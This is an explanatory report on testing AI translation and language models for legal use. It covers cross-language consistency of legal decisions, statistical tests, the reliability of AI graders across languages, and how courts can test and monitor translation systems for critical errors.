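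A test question can also fail because the law differs from what its writer assumed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes and other public bodies tested two models in ten languages. One of the prompts on copyright violations was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The reviewers of the Cantonese answers applied Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired, so the prompt did not test what its writers intended.

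Many of the test cases should be close, because a model will probably give the same answer in every language when a case is clear, such as denying bail to someone who has already fled twice. Others should have a settled answer, so that the developer can tell in which languages the model is wrong.

Two lawyers fluent in both languages should then confirm that each pair of files is equivalent. It is easy to miss a fluent mistranslation when reading the files side by side. In a stricter method, each lawyer reads only one version and writes down who did what, every date and amount, and what the applicant wants, and then the two compare notes. Yang and colleagues similarly had two legally trained reviewers examine each of their legal questions independently, and the team settled disagreements by going back to official sources.

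Translators must preserve the errors and contradictions in a case file. If a witness contradicts herself in English but not in Punjabi, the Punjabi version describes a stronger case. For the same reason, Yin told a language model to preserve every factual and mathematical error when translating pairs of answers into Chinese.

Software can do part of the checking. Yin's program looked for missing text, sharp drops in length and mismatched numbers, and flagged 19 of 419 items. Without those items, the share of judgments that changed with the language fell only slightly, from 10.7–14.4% to 9.1–13.8%. But a program like this can't detect a wrong legal term, and it flags some harmless changes, such as a converted unit.

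### Translations that read unnaturally

A faithful translation can still be unlike anything a local lawyer would write. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) cites several studies in which results from machine-translated tests matched human judgments poorly. In the joint exercise, translation software kept producing Mandarin instead of Cantonese, and its output needed heavy editing. Translated prompts that kept English names also mixed languages in a way that real users might not.

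Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and cultural references to each language. That suits a general safety test but is risky in a legal one. A new name can suggest a different religion or ethnic group, and a model might react to that instead of the language. It is safer to start with facts that are natural in both languages, such as a dispute between two Punjabi families in Ludhiana.

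Developers can also have lawyers write half of the cases in Punjabi and translate those into English. If the model treats Punjabi differently only in the cases that were first written in English, awkward translation is a likely explanation. If the difference appears in both halves, it probably comes from the language itself.

### Separating translation from reasoning

Developers should test the model on the English file and three other versions of it: a human translation into Punjabi, a machine translation into Punjabi, and a machine translation of the human Punjabi version back into English. The last version represents a court that translates everything into English before using the model.

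| Compare the answers to | With the answers to | A difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| The English file | The human translation | Reasoning that depends on the language |
| The human translation | The machine translation | Errors in translation into Punjabi |
| The English file | The Punjabi file translated back into English | Errors in translation into English |

Suppose the model grants bail on the English file and on the human translation, but denies it on the machine translation. The reasoning is the same in both languages, so the developer should look for an error in the machine translation, such as a missing "not". If the model denies bail on the human translation too, a better translator won't fix the difference.

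A developer might also compare direct answers in Punjabi with answers after translation into English. This shows which approach works better for a Punjabi speaker, but not why, because the approaches differ in both translation and reasoning.

Any translation also rewords the text, so even the first comparison in the table changes more than the language. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites research in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, substantially altered models' accuracy. The developer should therefore also test a reworded English file. If rewording changes as many decisions as switching to Punjabi does, the model is sensitive to wording in general, and the language may not be the main problem.

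A second control is to change a fact that should change the outcome, because a model that ignores the facts will look consistent across languages. If the applicant has no criminal record in one version and three convictions for absconding in another, the model's answer should usually differ between the two versions in every language.

Developers should also keep the instructions in one language throughout or test their translation separately. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the case file or the instructions changed the answer.

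### What to record

The decision to grant or deny is the easiest result to compare, but two answers with the same decision can treat a litigant differently.

| Record | How to compare it |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Count the cases that change, separately for each direction |
| Amount or sentence length | Subtract the English figure from the Punjabi one in each case |
| Authorities cited | Check that each exists, applies and supports the conclusion |
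| Facts omitted | Mark the answer against a list of the facts that matter |
| Refusals and unusable answers | Count them as separate outcomes |
| Stated confidence | Check how often answers at each level are right |

Averages can hide differences in amounts, such as the length of prison terms. If a model suggests terms that are six months longer in Punjabi for half of the cases and six months shorter for the rest, the average term stays the same. The developer should therefore report the size of the individual differences as well as their average.

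Developers should score the legal authorities a model cites separately from its conclusions, because a model can reach the right conclusion and cite the wrong law. For questions about a single jurisdiction, Yang and colleagues calculated a combined score, in which a citation earns credit only if the conclusion is right. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 66.6 and GPT-5.6 scored 59.8, even though GLM-5.2 reached slightly fewer correct conclusions.

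The consistency figures in Barmettler's test of Swiss ballots left out refusals, which makes a model look more consistent than it is. The joint exercise had to add a "not applicable" label for answers that were unusable but weren't refusals, and Vij and colleagues suggest further labels for invented, off-topic, meaningless and mixed-language text.

Recording a model's confidence is useful only if developers also record whether its answers are correct. If a model reports 90% confidence in both English and Punjabi, but is right 90% of the time in English and 70% in Punjabi, it gives Punjabi speakers false assurance.

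### Measuring run-to-run disagreement

Some English and Punjabi answers will differ by chance, because the model can also give different answers to the same case within one language. To learn how many, developers have to repeat every case in each language. They should use the finished product's settings. Many researchers minimise randomness to make a test repeatable, but this can understate how much the answers vary in normal use.

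Repeating a test in English doesn't show how much a model's results vary in other languages. Testers in the joint exercise ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, found the results consistent enough, and then reported a single run for every language. As a result, the variation between runs in Telugu and Kiswahili was unknown. Vij and colleagues now recommend several runs in all languages.

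The size of the language effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model grants a particular application with probability *p* in English and *q* in Punjabi, and that the runs are independent. The chances that two runs disagree are:

- two English runs: 2*p*(1 − *p*)
- two Punjabi runs: 2*q*(1 − *q*)
- one English and one Punjabi run: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

The third chance equals the average of the first two plus (*p* − *q*)². If the language makes no difference, *p* equals *q*, and the English and Punjabi runs disagree only as often as repeated runs in one language do. Any extra disagreement, averaged over all the cases, measures how much the language shifts the model's decisions in either direction.

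Published consistency figures don't always use this definition. Ioannou and colleagues calculate the share of runs that give the most common answer. If two runs disagree on 4% of cases, their formula gives 98% consistency rather than 96%, because it counts each disagreement as half consistent. Comparing that 98% with the share of cases on which two languages agree would exaggerate the effect of language.

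### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer tests 500 matched bail applications, using faithful human translations. Repeated runs disagree on 4% of cases in English and 5% in Punjabi. The developer then chooses one English run and one Punjabi run before looking at the results, and compares them.

| | Punjabi: grant | Punjabi: deny |
|---|---|---|
| English: grant | 210 | 40 |
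| English: deny | 15 | 235 |

The model's answers differ between the two languages in 55 cases, or 11%. Run-to-run variation would explain about 4.5%, the average of the two rates, so the excess is about 6.5 percentage points, or 32 to 33 cases.

The changes also lean one way. The model grants 250 applications in English (50%) and 225 in Punjabi (45%). McNemar's test shows whether a gap like this could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 445 cases with the same outcome and looks only at the 55 that changed. If the language had no effect on the grant rate, a change from grant to deny would be as likely as the reverse, so the 55 cases would behave like coin tosses. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their total:

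(40 − 15)² / 55 = 11.4

If language had no effect, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 11.4 less than once in 1,000 tests, so *p* is below 0.001. An exact calculation based on coin tosses gives a *p* of almost exactly 0.001. The grant rate is 5 percentage points lower in Punjabi, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points.

If the developer ignored the pairing and compared 50% with 45% using an ordinary test for two unrelated sets of cases, *p* would be about 0.11, and the developer might dismiss the difference as noise.

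But McNemar's test detects changes only when they go more often in one direction than the other. If 28 cases had gone from grant to deny and 27 the other way, the test statistic would be close to zero, even though the language would have changed the outcome for many applicants. Disagreement between languages would still exceed run-to-run disagreement by 6.5 points. To check whether such an excess could be due to chance, a developer with several runs per language can shuffle the language labels within each case thousands of times and see how often the shuffled data produce an excess at least as large.

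Running 500 cases five times doesn't produce 2,500 independent cases, so the test should use one chosen run, or the majority answer, for each case. Variations on one dispute aren't independent either. Yang and colleagues made seven sets of facts for each of 55 legal issues. This covers each issue thoroughly, but a model that misunderstands an issue in Punjabi may fail all seven, so the analysis should treat related cases as a group.

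A small test can easily miss a real effect. With 100 cases and similar proportions, eight decisions might change from grant to deny and three from deny to grant, giving an exact *p* of about 0.23. The test would be too small to tell whether the model treats the languages equally.

The lawyers are likely to be the main expense. If two of them spend half an hour each on every case, checking 500 cases takes 500 hours per language. Developers may have to use fewer cases in languages with few bilingual lawyers, and should then publish the confidence interval to show how large an effect the test could have missed.

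### Testing many languages

The more languages a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look different by chance. Suppose the developer compares English with the 18 languages into which India's Supreme Court translates judgments, and flags any language with a *p* below 0.05. If the tests were independent and language made no difference, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%.

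The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 18 languages, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0028. The hypothetical Punjabi result is still significant, but the stricter threshold can make tests miss smaller effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged languages. The developer sorts the *p* values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/18 of 0.05, the second with 2/18 of 0.05, and so on. The last value at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. If the four smallest values were 0.0008, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.03, and the rest were above 0.05, this method would flag three languages, while Bonferroni's would flag only one.

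Barmettler applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 48 comparisons (six language pairs for each of eight models). Developers should choose the correction before seeing the results, and publish which languages passed as well as which failed.

### When the grader is weaker in some languages

A program can compare outcomes, amounts and article numbers, but it can't check whether an explanation leaves out a key fact. For that, developers often use an AI grader, a language model that assesses another model's answers. If the grader is less accurate in Punjabi, it can show a gap that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Suppose a model is right in 90% of English cases and 80% of Punjabi ones. A grader that makes no mistakes in English, but accepts half of the wrong Punjabi answers along with all the correct ones, will report 90% for both languages.

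In the joint exercise, the AI grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 8.3% in French and no more than 5% in English. The most common reason was that the grader accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. A grader might similarly accept a legal answer that states the right rule but misapplies it.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that graders did best in European languages, then Asian, then African ones. Even Chinese and Japanese trailed Italian, so the amount of training data can't be the whole explanation.

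Graders can also be too generous in languages with less data. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, one grader using the same pass mark accepted 23% of answers in English but 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian. It correctly picked the better of two answers 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who checked only how well it ranked answers would have missed most of the problem.

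The strongest current graders are much more consistent, at least on multiple-choice exam questions, which are much easier to check than a page of legal reasoning. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* tested whether three graders could tell right answers from wrong ones in 23 languages. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, Jev 93.4% and Qwen3.8-27B 85.7%. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts changed from right in English to wrong, and only 1.4% changed from wrong to right. Jev's errors were mostly accepting wrong answers, while Qwen's were mostly rejecting correct ones, so replacing one grader with the other could reverse an apparent gap between languages.

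Vague criteria make an AI grader less consistent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts as a grader in English and Hindi. The model applied a criterion called "Explanation" inconsistently, sometimes checking for the reasoning behind an answer and sometimes for supporting evidence. A legal test should use narrower questions, such as "Does the answer mention that the applicant surrendered voluntarily?" *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five older models in 25 languages and found that yes/no verdicts were usually more consistent than scores from 1 to 5.

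It is less clear whether the grader's instructions need translating. With Jev, translating them barely changed accuracy on the exam questions (89.39% with English instructions, 89.21% with translated ones). But *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which the ranking of the graders themselves changed when researchers translated the instructions into five languages. English instructions are a reasonable default if developers have checked them with the grader they plan to use.

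Whichever grader they choose, developers should compare its grades with those of bilingual lawyers in every language. Researchers often skip this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI graders outside English or in several languages. In 23 of them, researchers compared the grader with people or known answers in at least one language, but some did so only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and 15 relied on a single family of models. None covered an Indigenous American language, so they offer no evidence about grading in Mam or Triqui, languages that California's courts need.

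A cheaper check is to translate the answers into English and see whether the grader's verdicts change, as *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) did. A change is a useful warning, but the translation could have caused it. Developers can also plant errors to see whether the grader catches them. According to *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, another team reversed the meaning of grading criteria and found that the grader often gave the same verdict. If a grader passes an explanation that cites a repealed statute, the developer should not use that grader to check citations in that language.

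### Agreement on a wrong answer

Developers can use the cases with settled answers to find where a model is consistent across languages but wrong. For each pair of languages, they should report how often both answers are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. Lawyers should supply the correct answers because, as Yang and colleagues note, models can agree and still get the law wrong.

Fleiss' kappa can also be low even when a model's verdicts nearly always match across languages. It measures agreement beyond the level expected by chance, and that level is very high when a grader gives nearly the same verdict every time. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3. All the answers in their test were correct, and on one set of questions GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of them with a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o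 had a higher kappa, 0.37, but its verdicts matched only about 91% of the time. Developers should publish the percentage of matching verdicts alongside kappa.

### Averages and developers' published results

An average over many languages can hide very poor performance in one of them. Jev's agreement with its English verdicts averaged 93.4%, but it was 77.5% in Yoruba. Agreement was 96.8% in Albanian, which is also classed as low-resource in the test, so even an average for low-resource languages would have misled speakers of both.

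Developers publish some multilingual results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. For example, in a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a reader's summary lists scores of 93.2%, 92.9% and 90.5% on three multilingual tests. A high average can hide a low score in one language. In a test of 40 languages, a model could average 93.2% by scoring 94.2% in 39 of them and 54.2% in the last.

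In 2024 OpenAI published results for individual languages in its system card for GPT-4o. The company had worked with outside researchers to write tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On one test, GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English, 58.5% in Hausa, 42.7% in Amharic and 37.4% in Northern Sotho. The model is long out of date, but listing a separate score for each language is still useful because a court can look up the one it needs.

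Even separate accuracy scores for each language don't measure whether a model gives the same answers in both. In Yin's test, the four graders averaged 92.7% accuracy in English on the most natural set of questions, yet 12.9% of their choices changed when the same questions appeared in Chinese. For legal use, a system card would also need to report the number of matched cases in each language, how often repeated runs disagree, how many answers change in each direction, and how often the model refuses to answer.

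## How should a court test a system before use and monitor it afterwards?

A court usually can't retrain a translation system it buys, but it can decide which languages and tasks to use it for. To decide well, the court has to test the system on its own documents and conversations, count the critical errors in each language, and test again whenever the software changes.

No court appears to have published a complete protocol for testing and monitoring these systems, perhaps because few have needed one. Spulak reports that only one of the 11 state language access managers who replied to a National Center for State Courts survey used machine translation in any form. Orange County's court has published the most about its own testing, but a shortage of interpreters kept the court from launching as cautiously as it had planned.

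### Building a local test set

A court should test the system on both a random sample of ordinary documents and conversations, to estimate how often it fails, and a set of deliberately difficult cases, to find where it fails. The court should report the two results separately, because a system that fails on a tenth of the difficult cases may fail much less often in daily use.

The random sample can come from the past year's notices, orders and conversations at the counter, with names and addresses replaced. A court with no record of its conversations can ask clerks to write down the questions they hear over a few weeks. Published forms make a weak test, since a vendor may have trained the system on them and their official translations. The court should also avoid showing the vendor the difficult cases, because the vendor could adjust the system to pass them.

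The table suggests eight kinds of difficult case. The examples are invented, but most of these features caused errors in California's counter app.

| Feature | Test case | Critical error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The restraining order does not end on Friday" | The order ends on Friday |
| Date | "Come back on 3/4", meaning March 4 | April 3 |
| Sum | "You owe fifteen fifty", meaning $15.50 | $1,550 |
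| Party role | "The person asking for protection signs here" | The other party signs |
| Plea | "You can plead no contest" | Any wording that hides the choice of a plea |
| Dropped subject | "Dijo que iba a volver" (someone said that someone would come back) | The wrong person is coming back |
| Spelling | "Nesesito aser una sita", for "Necesito hacer una cita" ("I need to make an appointment") | A different request |
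| Noisy speech | "You have fifteen days", with another clerk talking nearby | Fifty days |

A court should pair each test case with one that means the opposite, such as "The order does not end on Friday" and "The order ends on Friday." Otherwise, a system that gives the same answer regardless of the wording will look reliable if the test only includes cases where that answer is correct.

Local speakers should write many of the test cases, because they will know spellings and expressions that a vendor's test leaves out. In survey responses that California Rural Legal Assistance obtained, staff in Santa Barbara complained that California's app did not translate "improper Spanish", and a respondent in Yolo County found that accuracy depended on dialect and region. The National Center for State Courts recommends that interpreters, native speakers and members of the language communities join the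 committee that oversees a translation project.

### From what was said to what was read

A test of a translation app for court counters should cover the whole process, from the speaker's words to the text on the listener's screen. California's 2020 test judged transcription and translation separately, so it didn't show how transcription errors affected the translation.

A court could give a volunteer a card describing a situation, such as "You can't pay a $700 fine by Friday", and ask the volunteer to explain it to a clerk in their own words. The volunteer and clerk would talk through the app at a working counter, using the court's microphone, with the usual noise. Reviewers would then compare a recording of each message with the text the other person read. Where the two differ, the app's transcript shows whether speech recognition or translation caused the error.

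Afterwards, an interpreter should ask the volunteer what they have to do and by when, and someone should ask the clerk what the volunteer wanted. The answers show which errors misled people and which they noticed and corrected. A court should record both kinds, because the next visitor may not notice the same errors.

A court has to test translation both into and out of English. Orange County left translation into English until the last of its three phases. That is reasonable for a court that mainly translates its own documents, but a court that uses the system for conversations has to test both directions from the first day.

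California's 2020 test used blind scoring, which is worth copying. According to the Judicial Council of California, the test site showed the four companies' transcriptions in random order and revealed each company's name only after the tester had scored its work. This kept a company's reputation from influencing its score.

### Scoring errors by legal consequence

Courts can use an existing scoring scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which is widely used by translation companies and researchers. Reviewers label each error by type and severity, and a formula turns the labels into a score. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes seven broad types of error, including accuracy, which covers additions, omissions and mistranslations. MQM's *Preliminary Stage* lists default penalties of 0 points for a neutral error,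 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a severe one.

Prieto Ramos (2023), in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, drew on MQM to design a scheme for scoring legal translations in international institutions. Penalties range from 1 to 5 points, and a critical error can disqualify the whole text. His example of a critical error is a translation that turns $870,941 in interest into $870.94 million.

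Some of his other ratings would be too lenient for a court. He deducts 2 points for a wrong year for a change in the law when it is the first of several mentions, presumably because readers can correct it from the later ones, but a visitor at a counter may see a date only once. He deducts 3 points for reversing the meaning of "for-profit" in a legal definition, although that error could change who has to obey the law.

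Averaging can also hide serious errors. In a 3,000-word judgment, a single 3-point error averages 1 point per 1,000 words. That is within the numerical range for "acceptable", even though the scheme describes that level as allowing only minor errors. Under MQM's default penalties, a 5,000-word document whose only error is severe would get a basic score of 99.5 out of 100.

A court can therefore borrow the error types, but it should count critical errors separately and fail any document that contains one. Three levels would be enough.

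| Level | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could change a right, duty, deadline, party or outcome | "15 days" becomes "50 days" |
| Serious | The reader can't act without asking again | The name of a required form is unintelligible |
| Minor | The reader still understands what to do | Clumsy word order |

The severity level assigned to an error should depend on what the error might lead a reader to do, regardless of its type. Prieto Ramos notes that even a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage.

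### Two reviewers for each language

The Judicial Council of California's *Tips for Evaluating Translators* (2023) encourages courts to have a second, similarly qualified translator review every translation. Software needs at least as much scrutiny, so two reviewers should score the test output separately, without knowing which system produced it, then discuss their differences. A lawyer can settle questions about legal consequences.

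The reviewers will often disagree. In *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), a study of translation involving Korean, two undergraduates scored 100 passages using an MQM-style scheme. The reported correlations between their scores were 0.54 for accuracy, 0.57 for fluency and 0.34 for style, where 1 would be a perfect match. Experienced legal translators might agree more closely. Lommel and colleagues argue that ambiguity in language makes some disagreement unavoidable, but that trained reviewers tend to agree on larger samples.

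A court should also publish how often its reviewers agree overall and how often they agree on critical errors, because overall agreement can be high even when they disagree about most of the errors. Suppose two reviewers read 300 exchanges. One flags eight critical errors and the other flags six, including four that the first also flagged. All ten errors prove to be real. The reviewers agree on 294 exchanges, or 98%, but on only four of the ten errors.

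The overlap also helps to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. The second reviewer found four of the first one's eight errors, or 50%. If the second reviewer caught 50% of all critical errors and found six, there were about 12 in total. The two reviewers found 10 between them, so they missed about two. The real number missed is probably higher, because a second expert is more likely to miss an error that the first one missed.

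### Why back-translation can hide errors

Courts without reviewers may consider back-translation, in which software translates the output back into English and someone compares the result with the original. An English-speaking clerk can do this for any language, but the second translation can hide a mistake in the first.

Software could translate "Traiga el periódico", the California app's mistaken request for a newspaper, back as "Bring the paper", because "paper" can also mean a newspaper. This would match the original English exactly, but the visitor would still look for a newspaper. A language model can also correct a bad translation when translating it back, by inferring the intended meaning of the garbled text.

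Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. A good Spanish translation of "arraignment", the hearing at which a defendant hears the charges, might be translated back into English as "reading of the charges", which a clerk could mistake for an error.

A mismatch between the original sentence and its back-translation is a reason to send the sentence to a reviewer. Back-translation can find some errors with little effort, but it is unsuitable for approving a system because a translation can be wrong even when the back-translation matches the original.

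### How much a clean test proves

A system that makes no critical errors in a test may still make them in use. If the true rate of critical errors is *p* and the exchanges are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* exchanges is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible rate after such a test is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Exchanges tested without a critical error | Highest plausible rate | Errors at that rate in 10,000 exchanges |
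|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 720 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A court with 10,000 exchanges a year could therefore approve a system after 300 clean test exchanges, and the system could still mislead about 100 people a year. The real number may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 100. A test of 60 exchanges is far too small for this court, because it would come out clean 55% of the time even if the true error rate were 1%.

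These figures hold only if the reviewers find every critical error. If they find only 80%, the limit after 300 exchanges with no critical errors found rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The figures also require a varied sample, and Lommel and colleagues warn that translation errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. Three hundred conversations about parking fines, all with the same two speakers, would reveal little about how the system performs in child custody cases.

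A language with only 40 exchanges a year is harder to monitor. If reviewers check all 40 and find no critical errors, those 40 visitors were probably safe, but the critical error rate could still be 7%, or about three errors in the next 40 exchanges. If they check only ten and find none, the other 30 could contain as many as nine. Collecting 300 real exchanges would take seven and a half years, and by then the vendor will almost certainly have replaced the model.

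A court with too little test data in one language can't make up for it with results from other languages. Three hundred error-free exchanges in Spanish are almost no evidence of how well the system handles Punjabi. Acted conversations or exchanges from other courts would help, provided they all use the same version of the software.

### Approving one language and one use at a time

A single approval for "translation" would let a court use a system for Punjabi restraining orders based on evidence about Spanish directions. The table shows how a court might split the approval into separate decisions.

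| Use | Evidence needed in that language | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Directions and opening hours | A short test in both directions | Phone interpreter |
| Drafts of forms and notices | A test showing that correcting drafts takes less time than translating afresh | Human translator |
| Fees, deadlines and which form to use | At least 300 exchanges without a critical error | Phone interpreter |
| Pleas, evictions and restraining orders | None would be enough for now | Qualified interpreter |

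Spulak's guide rules out the third use, along with any other machine translation of legal or procedural information. That is the safer policy where a phone interpreter is available. A court that allows the use anyway should decide how many people it is willing to mislead in a year, because a count such as 100 people is harder to overlook than a rate such as 1%.

A court should treat any language or use it hasn't tested as unapproved. California's app offered over 130 languages, so a clerk could select one that nobody had checked. Blocking untested languages in the software is more reliable than asking clerks to remember which ones are approved.

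The fallback has to be available while the visitor is at the counter. Courts could share interpreters for rare languages by video. However, only 16 California courts reported lending an employee interpreter remotely to another county, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026). The council's staff are compiling a directory of video interpreters for emerging languages. If no interpreter is free, the court can book an appointment and extend any deadline that would pass before then.

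### Orange County's test and early launch

Orange County planned to move from low-risk documents to harder ones. It started with educational materials and video scripts, and certified language professionals reviewed 113 translated sections. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* gives the results.

| Result | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| No changes needed | 80% | 57% |
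| Minor corrections needed | 17% | 39% |
| Major errors | 3% | 4% |
| BLEU score | 66.21 | 63.71 |

The BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, are almost the same, but far fewer Vietnamese sections were ready to use. A court that looked only at BLEU would have missed most of this gap. The difference in major errors is about one section, which is too small to mean much.

The court then compared Microsoft's translator with a language model. *Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), written by two of the court's executives, reports that a certified Spanish translator scored both systems' translations without knowing which was which. The language model averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Microsoft's translator averaged 2.80. But the scale ran from "Incoherent" to "Fluent and Natural", so a fluent sentence with the wrong date could have earned a 5.

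In a second comparison, which covered meaning as well as style, another language model graded 400 items against official translations. It gave the new system 3.85 for Spanish, compared with 3.58 for Microsoft's. The smaller gap suggests that much of the improvement may have been in fluency. The slides include no such comparison for Vietnamese, and no information on whether any of the official translations were among the forms and notices used to train the system.

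The next phase covered reports in juvenile dependency cases, in which a judge decides whether a child can safely live at home. Sanchez and Howard describe a plan to start in mid-September 2025 with one courtroom and one type of report. During what they call an interpreter crisis, the court instead introduced the system on August 21 for all reports in all dependency courtrooms.

The court had reasons to hurry because the reports often run to more than 75 pages, and interpreters spent hours translating each one aloud. But with a 3% rate of major errors per section, a report with 30 sections like those in the first phase would have a 60% chance of containing at least one major error, assuming errors occurred independently.

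That figure may not apply to the system the court launched, because staff had since trained it on sample reports and the published error rates are probably for Microsoft's translator. The slides mention further quality checks but don't give an error rate for the juvenile reports or state whether a translator corrected each report before a parent read it. A court can decide in advance which checks it will keep when interpreters are short.

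### Monitoring after launch

Spulak recommends keeping a record of inputs and outputs. For spoken conversations, this record should include the audio, because the software's transcript may not match what was said. Each record should also give the language, what the system was used for, and the model version.

Reviewers should check a sample from every language each month. If 40 of 10,000 exchanges are in a rare language, a random 3% sample would include 300 exchanges but, on average, only about one in that language, and there is a 30% chance it would include none. Courts should therefore review all exchanges in the rarest languages and a random sample from each of the others.

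Complaints can't replace this review. In a survey, 54 California courts reported fewer than ten complaints in total about language access of any kind in 2024–25. The counter app was in use at the time, and most people it misled would have had no way to know. The Judicial Council of California attributes a drop in complaints about interpreter availability to better recruitment, but a low total is very weak evidence of how often translations are wrong.

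Courts can make errors easier to report by giving visitors a copy of the conversation in both languages, along with human-translated instructions for making a complaint. A relative or lawyer might then spot a mistake before the deadline. Spulak recommends that the complaints procedure state who decides, what evidence they will consider and what redress is possible. When a review finds a critical error, the court should contact the person affected without waiting for a complaint.

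A court should test a system again when its model changes, but vendors can change a model without the court noticing. Google announced updates that brought its Gemini model into Google Translate in December 2025 and February 2026, while California's courts were still using an app built on Google's translation software. It is unclear whether the updates reached the app.

A contract can require the vendor to notify the court of changes and keep the old version available until the court has tested the new one. The court can also run the same 50 sentences through the system every week. If several translations change at once, the vendor has probably changed the system.

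A stopping rule is most useful if the court sets it before launch, when nobody depends on the system yet. Suppose a court reviews 100 exchanges a month in one language and suspends the system if it finds three or more critical errors. A system with a true critical error rate of 1% would trigger the rule in about 8% of months, and one with a rate of 5% in about 88%. For a language with 40 exchanges a year, one critical error should be enough to suspend the system.

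Some errors justify suspending the system immediately, even if staff find only one. If the system mistranslates "no contest", it may do so for every defendant who asks about that plea. Staff should then use interpreters until the system passes a new test.

Courts should publish the number of exchanges tested in each language, the critical errors found, how often the reviewers agreed, the model version and any suspensions. Other courts could then avoid repeating the tests, and lawyers could tell whether a client had used the system during a month when it performed poorly.

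### Privacy

The recordings that let a court trace errors can also reveal private information about the people recorded. Visitors to a counter may describe violence at home or mention their immigration status. The Judicial Council of California warned in 2020 that stored conversations might become public records, and advised courts to consider rules on storage, retention and notice to users. Advocates later obtained logs from the counter app through records requests.

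A court can reduce the risk by keeping recordings on its own systems, limiting access and deleting them after a fixed period unless there is a complaint or a pending case. The period must be long enough for people to discover an error, which they may not do until they miss a hearing. The National Center for State Courts also advises confidentiality agreements for outside reviewers.

According to Spulak, the SAFE-AI Task Force recommends that people be able to refuse data storage without penalty. This is fair to visitors but leaves gaps in the court's evidence of how well the system works. If people with the most sensitive cases refuse most often, the court will know least about the conversations in which errors do the most harm. The court can fill part of this gap by testing the system on acted conversations about the same subjects.

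### Who pays for rare languages?

Testing is affordable for common languages but hard to justify for rare ones. If two reviewers each spend six minutes on every exchange, a test of 300 exchanges takes 60 hours of their time. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $3,000 for each language, not including the cost of volunteers and retests.

Phone interpreters for 10,000 ten-minute conversations a year would cost about $100,000 to $200,000 at California's 2017 prices, so the test is a small expense by comparison. Interpreters for 40 conversations would cost about $400 to $800, so a court with that few should hire interpreters instead, if it can find them.

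If it can't, the state is better placed than a single court to pay for a test. Eight courts with 40 exchanges a year each would together have 320, and one set of acted conversations in Mam could serve every court in California. The state already gives its courts $2.35 million a year for language access signs and technology. The grants have paid for video equipment, kiosks and the translation of a chatbot, but accuracy testing is not among the project types listed for 2021–24.

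Vendors profit from advertising long lists of languages, so a contract could also require them to pay for an independent test of each language before the court enables it. The court would need to choose the reviewers and keep the test set.
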